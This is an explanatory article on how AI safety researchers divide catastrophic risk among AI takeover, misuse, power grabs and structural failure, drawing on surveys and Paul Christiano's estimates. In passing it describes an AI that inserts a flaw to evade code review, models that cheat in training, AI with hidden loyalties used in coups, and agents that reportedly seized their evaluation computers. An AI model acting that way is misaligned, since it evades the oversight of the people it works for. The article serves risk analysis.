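# How moderate AI safety researchers divide catastrophic risk among AI takeover, misuse, power grabs and structural failure

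## Four kinds of AI catastrophe and how a risk is divided among them

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that advanced AI systems will cause, or help people cause, harm on the scale of a world war or worse. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines a catastrophe as at least several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. AI has caused neither so far, so researchers' estimates of their probability are judgements based on argument and the behaviour of current systems.

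Those judgements differ enormously. At one end is the near-certain-doom view, which is close to what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the extinction doctrine. People who hold this view think superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically everything, would almost surely take over and kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods. They give other dangers little weight because they expect the takeover to come whatever terrorists or dictators do.

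Moderates are people working on AI risk who put the chance of an AI takeover between a few per cent and about 40 per cent. The label refers only to this range of estimates, and people within it disagree about a great deal. Because they all consider takeover a serious possibility but not the likely outcome, they have to decide how much attention other possible disasters deserve.

An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems gain lasting control over the future against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a small case in which training rewards a coding system for every change that its human reviewers accept and deploy, and the system comes to pursue deployment instead of good code. Once its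 developers give it more permissions, it inserts a flaw that lets it deploy code without review. A takeover would involve the same kind of behavior, but with control of armies and power grids instead of one company's software.

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm. A common worry, which Shah and colleagues share, is that a chatbot could guide an amateur through acquiring and releasing a dangerous pathogen.

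In an AI-enabled power grab, a person or small group uses AI to illegitimately seize control of a state or another powerful institution. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, imagine the head of an American government AI project who makes all new AI systems loyal to himself and, once the army has deployed them, orders combat robots to surround the White House. Such a coup could lead to extreme power concentration, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future, but so could wealth or control of information.

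Structural failure is harder to picture because competition, institutions and many smaller harms together produce the catastrophe, rather than a single misaligned system or malicious user. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, sketches one version in which companies rush profitable but unreliable AI into medicine, finance and diplomacy, misinformation and unrest spread, key decision-makers grow less capable, and regulators fail to keep up. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes the general mechanism, in which lesser disruptions wear down a society's resilience over a long period until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where each emission looks minor.

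### Where the scheme comes from

The idea of structural risk from AI goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short article for the security site Lawfare. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in the causal chain. They gave the example of Europe's railways in 1914. According to a prominent but still disputed account of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. The railways may therefore have helped to cause the war even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

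We can therefore classify a risk by asking whether a change in one person would have made the danger much smaller, for example if an engineer had been more careful or a criminal had lacked access to the technology. If so, "accident" or "misuse" describes the risk well enough. If the danger would have stayed about the same, the cause is the situation everyone was in.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed structure as a way of looking at risks, including ones that already had a label. Their example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive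 who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was therefore an accident with structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post that draws on their article, says that one could define a category of risks in which structural causes matter most, but that its boundaries would be vague.

Dafoe is also among the authors of the DeepMind paper, which contains a current version of the scheme. It concerns AGI, artificial general intelligence, which the authors take to mean AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They distinguish four areas:

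- Misuse: a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing it. An AI that runs a power grid might overload a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm arises among many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing one person's conduct or one system's alignment would not have prevented it.

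This scheme splits the old category of "accident" in two, according to what the AI knew. Shah and colleagues define knowledge broadly enough to include a bias the system learned in training, even if the system could not put it into words.

The paper divides the risks this way to group dangers that call for similar remedies, then sets two of the areas aside. It leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, should make severe harm from them much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. It leaves out structural risks because they often require new norms or institutions, which an AI company is badly placed to supply. Leaving out structural remedies therefore doesn't imply a low estimate of structural risk.

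A power grab by the people in charge of an AI project fits this scheme poorly, because DeepMind counts something as misuse only if it goes against the developer's intent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the greatest danger of hidden loyalties comes from leaders inside AI projects, and a system that helps the head of its own developer seize power is doing what that developer intends. It therefore makes sense to give power grabs their own category. Mistakes can be left off the list if DeepMind is right that they seldom cause severe harm by themselves.

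Many other lists exist. Chin collects schemes with two to six kinds of catastrophe, finds the sorting "fairly subjective", and proposes describing each risk along seven dimensions instead, such as whether anyone intended the harm and whether one agent or many produced it. That is probably the better way to understand a single scenario, but saying how much of the danger is takeover and how much is something else requires categories.

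### Choices that come before the evidence

A share of the risk is the part of a person's total probability of catastrophe that they assign to one kind. Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still report different shares.

One reason is that they count different outcomes. If they count deaths, an engineered pandemic weighs heavily and a bloodless dictatorship that lasts forever weighs nothing. If they count whether the future is permanently worse, the dictatorship counts in full, while a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions may not count at all if civilisation recovers. The word "existential" usually signals the second measure. In the review *Extinction of the human species*, it covers extinction, irrecoverable collapse short of extinction, and some dystopias. How much a takeover counts can also depend on the measure. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*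 assumes that a takeover has succeeded and treats the fraction of people who would die as a separate question.

The definition of catastrophe can also determine how the risk is divided. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, holds that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. That definition excludes almost all slow structural failure, however strong the evidence for it.

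Then there is the difference between conditional and unconditional probability. An unconditional figure answers the question "how likely is an AI takeover?" A conditional figure answers "given that a catastrophe has happened, how likely is it that the catastrophe was a takeover?" The total links them:

P(takeover) = P(catastrophe) × P(takeover | catastrophe)

The upright bar means "given". Two researchers could agree that half of all AI catastrophes would be takeovers but disagree about the total risk. One who puts the total at 10 per cent would give takeover 5 per cent, while one who puts it at 60 per cent would give takeover 30 per cent. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked researchers only the conditional question. They were to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and spread their probability over five scenarios and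 an "other" option. Their answers therefore don't show how likely they thought such a catastrophe was.

A risk's share of the total can also change when its probability does not. Suppose someone puts takeover at 20 per cent and everything else at 10, so that takeover makes up two thirds of the risk. If good news about alignment lowers takeover to 5 per cent, the other dangers rise from one third of the total to two thirds, though none of them has become more likely. This accounts for some of the difference between moderates and people who think doom is nearly certain, since a moderate can give bioterrorism a larger share of the risk without thinking it more probable than they do.

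The remaining choice is whether to estimate what would happen if people carried on as they are, or what will happen once governments and companies have noticed the danger and reacted. Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* states that its stories take place in a world that does little advance preparation. Many estimates don't specify which they assume. The choice affects the division because societies are better prepared for some dangers than for others. Shah and colleagues note that police forces, laws and intelligence services already work against deliberate mass harm, although AI could disrupt those defences. No comparable defences exist against a slow failure of institutions. A forecast that assumes a vigorous response may therefore lower the estimated risk of misuse more than that of structural failure. It may also make a danger look small because many people are working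 on it, in which case the low estimate would not justify stopping that work.

### Cases that fit under two headings

Even after these choices, some catastrophes fit more than one category. The clearest example is a war that AI makes possible, though the fighting itself might not involve AI. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a country's assured ability to retaliate after an enemy's first attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI might weaken it by helping a rival track missiles and submarines that used to be safe. A government that feared losing its weapons would then be under pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if its motives were purely defensive.

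They treat this as a structural risk. Martin puts AI-driven war under misuse, because he uses that word for any existential catastrophe that results from human decisions rather than from AI acting against its operators. Clarke and colleagues gave war its own scenario, separate from misuse. Their definition of a catastrophe due to AI covered a nuclear war that happened because nobody had built the AI that would have prevented it. When a reader pointed this out, they replied that they had intended it. If one side started the war in order to rule the world, it would be a power grab.

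The second case begins with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition trained into an AI system to serve one person or group while appearing to behave normally. Suppose that a company's chief executive plants one, the systems spread through the army, and the coup succeeds, but some months later the systems stop obeying him. The catastrophe began as a power grab and ended as an AI takeover. A commenter on the online summary of *AI-enabled coups* described a less clear-cut variant, in which the AIs are almost certain to prevail but temporarily keep a human leader who believes he is in charge, because he is convenient for international politics. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the AI systems that companies use internally, allows for such mixtures. It says the plotters in an AI-enabled coup may be the AI system itself, insiders with privileged access, people with rogue access, or several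 of these together.

The overlap matters little for choosing safeguards. Shah and colleagues, who say that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", suggest applying the remedies from each area that a mixed case touches. But overlap can inflate the total when probabilities are added. Suppose a forecaster estimates each kind separately, giving takeover 10 per cent, power grabs 6, misuse 3 and structural failure 3, which sum to 22. If the only overlap is a 4 per cent chance of the secretly loyal AI that later escapes, counted under both takeover and power grabs, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 18 per cent, because the probability that either of two events occurs is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both occur.

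Overlap between categories distorts the shares more than the total. If the forecaster files the shared 4 points under takeover, takeover has 10 of the 18 points and power grabs have 2. If the shared points go under power grabs, each category has 6, even though the forecaster's beliefs are the same. A rule would help, such as filing every case by who holds power at the end or by who took the first wrongful step, but these two rules would put the shared cases in different categories, and published estimates rarely state a rule. Clarke and colleagues forced the answers to add up to 100 per cent, which removes the error in the total but doesn't settle where to file the shared cases. They list the difficulty of keeping scenarios mutually exclusive among the survey's limitations.

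The same mistake can affect judgements about what work is worth doing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits that search AI systems for hidden loyalties, and point out that such safeguards help against takeover as well as coups. If audits eliminated the invented 4-point case, the total risk would fall by 4 points. Someone who counted those 4 points under each heading would think the audits twice as useful as they are.

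## The 2021 survey that asked researchers which AI catastrophe was likeliest

In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 people who worked on AI safety or AI governance, asking which catastrophes they had in mind. Critics had attacked the field's original scenarios, which came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the alternatives existed mostly as blog posts that few people had examined closely. Seventy-five people replied, and the results appeared in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

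The invitations went to a dozen organisations, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy, and to some independent researchers. Only one of the 43 respondents who gave an affiliation worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leading figures think doom is nearly certain, so that view had little representation.

Respondents had to assume that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, then divide 100 per cent among these five scenarios and an "other" option:

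- "Superintelligence": a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future ends up containing very little that people value. The name comes from Bostrom's 2014 book, though the survey's authors later thought it a mistake, because the book describes many other scenarios too.
- Influence-seeking AIs: developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Once the systems are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
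- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what they care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. Respondents were to leave out cases in which either of the scenarios above also happened.
- War: a war between humans, which would not have led to catastrophe without developments in AI, destroys humanity's prospects through nuclear, AI-enabled or other weapons.
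- Misuse: one or more people deliberately use AI in a way that causes an existential catastrophe, excluding the wars above.

The two middle scenarios of misaligned AI come from *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The less familiar one is about measurable goals. A blog post on the survey, *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, illustrates it with a robot policeman told to reduce the crime rate, which does so by making crimes harder to report. If systems like this ran most of society, the figures would look excellent while the conditions they were meant to measure got worse.

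The survey did not list power grabs or structural failure as separate scenarios. The same blog post classes a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent forever as misuse, alongside terrorists with bioweapons, and some respondents presumably did the same. Structural failure was missing too, though the scenario about measurable goals also unfolds slowly and without a decisive moment.

### Similar medians, strong disagreement

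The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other" was 20 per cent. The means were higher, at 15 to 18 per cent for the five scenarios and 25 per cent for "other". Hardly any respondents considered all the catastrophes about equally likely, even though the averages for the five scenarios were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario 5 per cent or less, and about half did so for at least two.

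Answers on "Superintelligence" differed from the mean by 13 percentage points on average. Clarke and colleagues calculated that if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, the average difference would have been about 28 points. The actual disagreement was nearly half as large as in that extreme case.

Medians can hide this because they don't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. Suppose three people divide their probability among three scenarios and "other". Each gives a different scenario 40 per cent, the other two scenarios 5 per cent each, and "other" 50 per cent. Every scenario then has a median of 5 per cent, although each person thinks one scenario is eight times as likely as either of the other two.

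The invented example also shows why one can't add medians. The three medians sum to 15 per cent, but all three people put 50 per cent on the three scenarios combined, so the median total is 50 per cent. In the survey, likewise, the medians for the three scenarios of misaligned AI add up to at most 37.5 per cent, but the median respondent's total for them was 50 per cent. The 50 per cent figure is the better guide to how much of the risk these researchers assigned to misaligned AI. It means a typical respondent thought an AI catastrophe was as likely to come from misaligned AI as from something else.

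The questionnaire also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, which the published summary leaves out. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, whose writer had seen the full paper, gives a median of about 10 per cent, with answers ranging from 0.1 to 100 per cent. Half of that would put misaligned AI at around 5 per cent, near the bottom of the moderate range. This figure is rough because the respondent with the median total may not be the one with the median share.

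According to the blog post, respondents were also slightly inclined to worry most about the problems closest to their own work. Those in government and policy gave more weight to war and misuse, and technical researchers to AI systems optimising for the wrong thing. The writer estimated from the paper's graphs that the difference was roughly 10 versus 15 per cent. It may reflect expertise, or people may choose a field because of what already worries them. Either way, inviting more policy specialists would probably have lowered the share for misaligned AI.

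Sixty-nine per cent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warn against concluding that these respondents had come to find a sudden takeover implausible, because they may only have come to expect another catastrophe to happen first.

Respondents reported low confidence in their estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (they had picked answers at random) to 6 (they were as sure as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

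### Problems with the question

The survey's most serious flaw was that it defined the catastrophe respondents had to imagine too broadly. The definition covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. It included takeovers, wars that a helpful AI would have prevented, and futures in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of what they could have achieved.

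One reader objected that this lumps together the danger of too much AI and the danger of too little, which call for opposite responses. Clarke defended the definition because better decisions about AI would have prevented the catastrophe in both cases, but he agreed that the instructions should have made this clear. He guessed that most participants hadn't thought of the odd cases and that the results were not badly distorted. "Other" was the natural choice for any participants who did think of them. For example, a war that AI might have prevented did not fit the war scenario, which required that AI developments had contributed to the disaster.

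"Other" is also hard to interpret because at least a few of the respondents who explained why they chose it described variations on the three scenarios of misaligned AI. The true share for misaligned AI was therefore probably somewhat above 50 per cent. The authors said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again.

Respondents were also not supposed to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This rule kept out some idle guesses, but the figures for different scenarios may come from different sets of people as a result. When a reader asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another, Clarke said that the correlations were weak but might have been stronger without the rule.

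In 2023 another reader tried to turn the results into priorities. He matched each scenario to a field of work and calculated that research on cooperation was only about half as important as research on the hardest version of the alignment problem. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this, given the uncertainty and the overlap between scenarios. He added that fields don't correspond to scenarios one to one, since certain kinds of better cooperation would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. The reader replied that uncertainty about the causes was a reason to spread effort across several. Both points seem right. The answers are a decent argument against working on misaligned AI alone, but they aren't enough to determine how much effort each alternative deserves.

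### Later surveys

No published survey appears to have repeated the 2021 one. As of May 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI researchers, listed only two surveys of AI safety and governance specialists in *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), and later ones have asked different questions.

A survey of 44 people from about the same time as Clarke's shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. Its author, who worked at MIRI, asked how likely an existential catastrophe was to result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30 per cent. Clarke's respondents gave a median of only 10 per cent for AI catastrophes of every kind, which should be at least as likely as this one kind. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who gave an affiliation, but the others who gave one still had a median of 26 per cent. Differences in wording and in who chose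 to answer must account for much of the gap.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports one researcher's interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how things might go wrong. Many named takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but the interviewer met more opposition to this view than expected. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that measured how convincing AI experts found various accounts of how disaster might happen. An expert can find several accounts convincing without saying how the risk divides among them.

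The closest thing to an update from inside the field is a February 2026 poll of attendees at a summit for leaders in work on existential risk. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, with no breakdown by cause. The organisers also asked whether the field should put more or fewer resources into particular dangers. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more for work on takeovers by humans using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state. The group leaned slightly towards fewer resources for work on takeover by misaligned AI, mostly because of attendees who expected AI able to do over 90 per cent of today's jobs to arrive after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more.

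They may not have thought power grabs were the larger danger, since someone could put most of the risk on misaligned AI and still want the next million dollars to go to power grabs because so few people work on them. One critic complained that the organisers had selected like-minded guests and recommended memos that argued for more work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

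Surveys of AI researchers in general are much larger, but they ask for the total risk of catastrophe. AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

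The group collected answers for the next round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. The median had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. This round also asked how much concern developments over the next thirty years deserved. Eighty-three per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Between 69 and 72 per cent said the same of growing inequality, authoritarian control of populations, and dangerous groups acquiring tools such as engineered viruses, and 46 per cent said it of powerful AI with badly set goals. But respondents could give every item a high rating, and they may worry about false information because it is already common, not because they expect it to end civilisation.

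Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to dividing the risk by asking for a separate probability for each of 24 risks. They used a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered over several rounds, saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and could revise their own. Assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, 18 per cent for the centralisation of power and about 17 per cent for misalignment. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, these estimates fell to 12, 11 and 9 per cent.

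Each risk has its own probability rather than a share of a total, and the figures add up to far more than 100 per cent because 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10 per cent. Some risks also include others. The one with the highest probability, "dangerous capabilities" at 21.5 per cent, covers mass harm from malicious people, misaligned systems or malfunction. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, and a cyberattack could cause such a loss without threatening humanity's future. This low threshold probably raises the figures for misuse relative to those for takeover.

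The Forecasting Research Institute polls AI experts and experienced forecasters and later checks their accuracy. In late spring 2026 it also asked about the overall likelihood that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of the news agency's reporting.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked the most direct recent question about causes, but its respondents were 241 language models. It asked them for the total probability and for the most likely primary cause out of four, one of which was loss of control over AI. Since the models learned from human writing, including writing about AI risk, their answers are poor independent evidence about which catastrophe is most likely.

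## Paul Christiano's 2023 probabilities

Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay supplied two of the survey's scenarios, published his own probabilities in a short post in April 2023. Because they come from one person, they can be added together, unlike the survey's medians. They also include the total risk.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. There he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. He was later head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board.

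Before the post, people mostly quoted him as giving a single number. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed him at 10 to 20 per cent, between estimates of 2 per cent and more than 90. On the podcast Bankless he gave 10 to 20 per cent for an AI takeover but up to even odds for a disaster soon after human-level AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *La sicurezza dell'IA finisce nelle mani della persona giusta (negli USA)*, an Italian news report. Christiano explained that he wrote the post largely because people had misread numbers he gave on a podcast. It answers three questions separately:

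| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by smarter systems that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through takeover, 9% for other reasons |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without takeover, 15% other failures |

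"Powerful" AI here means AI that makes human labour obsolete. The 15 per cent probability of takeover by systems that humans build includes any takeover before human mental work is basically obsolete.

### How much of the risk is takeover

Takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 points in the last row, or 48 per cent of the bad futures. If we count only futures in which most people die within ten years, takeover accounts for 11 of 20 points, or 55 per cent. The share is higher because half of Christiano's takeover probability involves deaths on that scale, compared with only 9 of the other 24 points.

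The 48 per cent depends on counting every takeover as irreversible damage, as Christiano did when he added the full 22 points. He thought many people might survive a takeover if the AI systems cared about them even a little, and he saw several plausible reasons why they might. But he expected a world run by systems that didn't care much about humans to be bad for humans even if they survived, so the chance that everyone would die made little difference to his priorities.

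A commenter noticed that the ten-year limit applies to the deaths but not explicitly to the takeovers, so the table doesn't show what fraction of takeovers eventually kill most people. If another 3 points of takeover risk led to mass death after the ten years, the fraction would be 14 out of 22, or 64 per cent, instead of half. The 46 per cent also has a ten-year limit, but it includes all 22 points of takeover risk, some of which might come later. Christiano replied that almost all the takeover risk fell within the ten years and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the rest. If 2 points came later, takeover would make up 20 of the remaining 44 points, or 45 per cent.

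Another correction would raise takeover's share. Christiano defined "most humans" as more than half, but he treated the 9 points of mass death without takeover as extinction when he calculated the 46 per cent. He acknowledged that this was imprecise but thought it was roughly right. The survivors of a war that killed 60 per cent of humanity might rebuild. If 3 of the 9 points were disasters from which humanity recovered, takeover would make up 22 of the remaining 43 points, or 51 per cent.

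Small changes in the assumptions can therefore move takeover's share of the risk above or below half. Christiano told readers to treat all his figures as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might give 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. He seems to have placed about half of the risk outside takeover. The median respondent to the 2021 survey also attributed half of the risk to misaligned AI, but Christiano's total risk estimate of 46 per cent was more than four times the survey's median of about 10 per cent.

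### What lies outside takeover

The 9 points of mass death cover events such as more destructive wars or terrorism, caused either directly by AI or by the rapid change that follows it. For the remaining 15 points, Christiano's examples are "driving ourselves crazy", creating a permanent dystopia, and making unwise commitments. These examples overlap with several categories in the first section. Terrorism is misuse, a permanent dystopia could begin with a power grab, and a society driving itself crazy sounds like structural failure. Christiano did not give separate figures for these, so we can't tell from his estimate which he thought most dangerous.

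One reader was surprised that Christiano rated the risk of humanity "going crazy" after getting AI about as high as the overall risk of takeover. The reader suggested that reducing this risk might be a great opportunity, if anyone could find a workable strategy, because so few people worked on it. Another reader thought it would probably be much harder to influence than takeover, because it would come later, when people already had an enormous amount of superhuman AI labour, so today's researchers would have less to contribute.

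Some of the 15 points may also not involve permanent damage. A third reader imagined a dictatorship in which AI keeps one immortal person in power for a thousand years. Humanity might still have a good future after the regime fell, but whether it ever fell could depend on that person's psychology. Counting only permanent damage would exclude some of these cases and raise takeover's share.

Christiano claimed little authority for this part of his estimate. Only the 15 per cent for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. He had thought about the other questions only "a bit in passing". By that description, 31 of his 46 points fall outside his research, including all 24 outside takeover. They show that a leading alignment researcher took these dangers seriously, but they are weak evidence of their size.

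### How effort changes the estimate

All the figures assume that people will do their best to prevent a catastrophe. In the comments under the post, Christiano estimated that if people made no effort to avoid a takeover, the probability of one by human-built AI systems would rise from 15 to about 50 per cent. If the neglect continued indefinitely and nothing else went wrong, he put the probability of an eventual takeover at perhaps 80 to 90 per cent.

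Christiano didn't think "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption, partly because it is hard to separate voluntary measures from government regulation. Companies also have commercial reasons to make their systems do what customers ask, so even a company with no interest in preventing takeovers would do some work that helps prevent them.

Christiano expected effort to reduce the risk from human-built systems from 50 to 15 per cent, so his 15 per cent estimate doesn't justify cutting safety work. Two moderates could also agree about how dangerous AI would be without safeguards and still report very different probabilities, because one trusts governments and companies to respond and the other doesn't.

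Assumptions about how much effort goes into preventing takeover also change its share of the risk. If nobody tried to prevent it and the other dangers stayed at 24 points, takeover by human-built systems alone would account for 50 of 74 points, about two thirds of the total. Takeover makes up only about half of Christiano's estimate partly because he expected people to work on preventing it.

The 35 points represent all effort together, so they don't show how much one more researcher or one more law would achieve. A reader asked Christiano how much more pessimistic he would become if every alignment researcher quit and nobody replaced them. He answered that his predictions had little to do with any alignment research then under way and depended more on how hard the problem would turn out to be. He didn't know, for example, whether AI systems would learn to deceive their trainers, whether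 models trained to answer easy questions honestly would do the same on hard ones, or how much intellectual work AI would do before it could take over.

The same uncertainty separated him from people who were nearly certain of doom. One commenter put the probability of disaster at 95 per cent or more if governance were absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano's figure was 50 per cent, partly because he assumed that people tried no measures at all, while the commenter assumed that whatever they tried would be insufficient. But Christiano thought they also disagreed about the facts. He had not found a persuasive argument that takeover was very likely by default, and he believed that companies might prevent it while trying to make a good product, or because their staff and leaders were modestly concerned. He said that someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix could reasonably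 double his takeover figures. That would give 44 per cent, slightly above the moderate range but still far from near certainty.

### A reply with less risk outside takeover

One commenter arrived at a similar probability of takeover but a much lower total. He gave a 60 per cent chance that alignment would be solved before AI took over the world, and a 40 per cent chance that takeover would come first. He gave misuse a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He also gave a 33 per cent chance that events would not fit any of his categories, which he called Knightian uncertainty, a term for uncertainty that is hard to quantify.

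He didn't show the intermediate steps, but his published results follow if the 10 per cent applies to the 67 per cent of cases that fit his categories, and the 60–40 split applies to what remains:

- Takeover: 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 24 per cent
- Misuse: 0.67 × 0.10 = 7 per cent
- A good outcome: 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 36 per cent

The first two add up to the commenter's 31 per cent for "doom". Takeover makes up more than three quarters of that total, compared with a little under half of Christiano's. The commenter said he was more sceptical of existential catastrophes without takeover because he thought the world was very robust and would take active effort to derail.

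Christiano agreed that the world was reasonably robust against extinction, but he did not think it was robust against takeover or other failures, because in those cases nothing outside the process would push events back on course. The commenter accepted this summary, so the two may have disagreed less than their totals suggest. The unclassified 33 per cent could also explain some of the difference. If half of it were disasters the commenter hadn't foreseen, takeover would make up about half of his bad outcomes, as it did for Christiano. The commenter suspected that their takeover figures were similar mainly because explicit probabilities aren't very informative on this subject.

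### What Christiano has said since

Christiano does not appear to have updated the full list, but he has given several new estimates for takeover. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the following year and 15 per cent over three years. The three-year figure matches his old one for takeover by human-built systems, but the old figure had no end date. Any risk after September 2029 would be added to the new 15 per cent, so his total could now be well above 22 per cent, though he didn't give one.

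He sounded more alarmed in November, when he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety in Toronto. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) includes the transcript, in which he describes the risk of a takeover within three years as high. He thought the odds would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the actual risk was much lower because they would not go that fast, but he still considered it exceptionally high with realistic policy responses. The coin flip resembles his 2023 estimate for a world that makes no effort, although building AI as fast as possible isn't quite the same assumption.

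A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He was comparing orders of magnitude, so the remark is also consistent with his September estimate of 4 per cent, which is four times 1 per cent, while 10 per cent is only two and a half times 4 per cent. His one-year estimate may have more than doubled since September, as the headline suggests, but the quote doesn't establish that. He had, however, raised his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI from 50 per cent to about two thirds in two months, while warning that the evidence was weak, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

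Some of what Christiano didn't know in 2023 has also become clearer. In the introduction to the lectures, he and Wiblin describe AI models that cheat to get high scores in training and sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise them. They also discuss a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face and took over the computers running the agents' evaluation. Christiano thinks the incident unfolded in nearly the same way as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control.

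Christiano now expects less from companies acting alone than he did in 2023, when he thought their ordinary incentives and modest concern might be enough. In his September statement, he wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that doing so would require domestic and international coordination. By November he also wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. Otherwise, he argued, a company that slowed down for safety could lose its methods to a rival that didn't.

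The September statement gives no figures for war, terrorism or dystopia. If Christiano now thinks takeover is more likely than he did in 2023, and the other dangers are no more likely, takeover's share of his total has risen above 48 per cent.

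## The estimates of Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research

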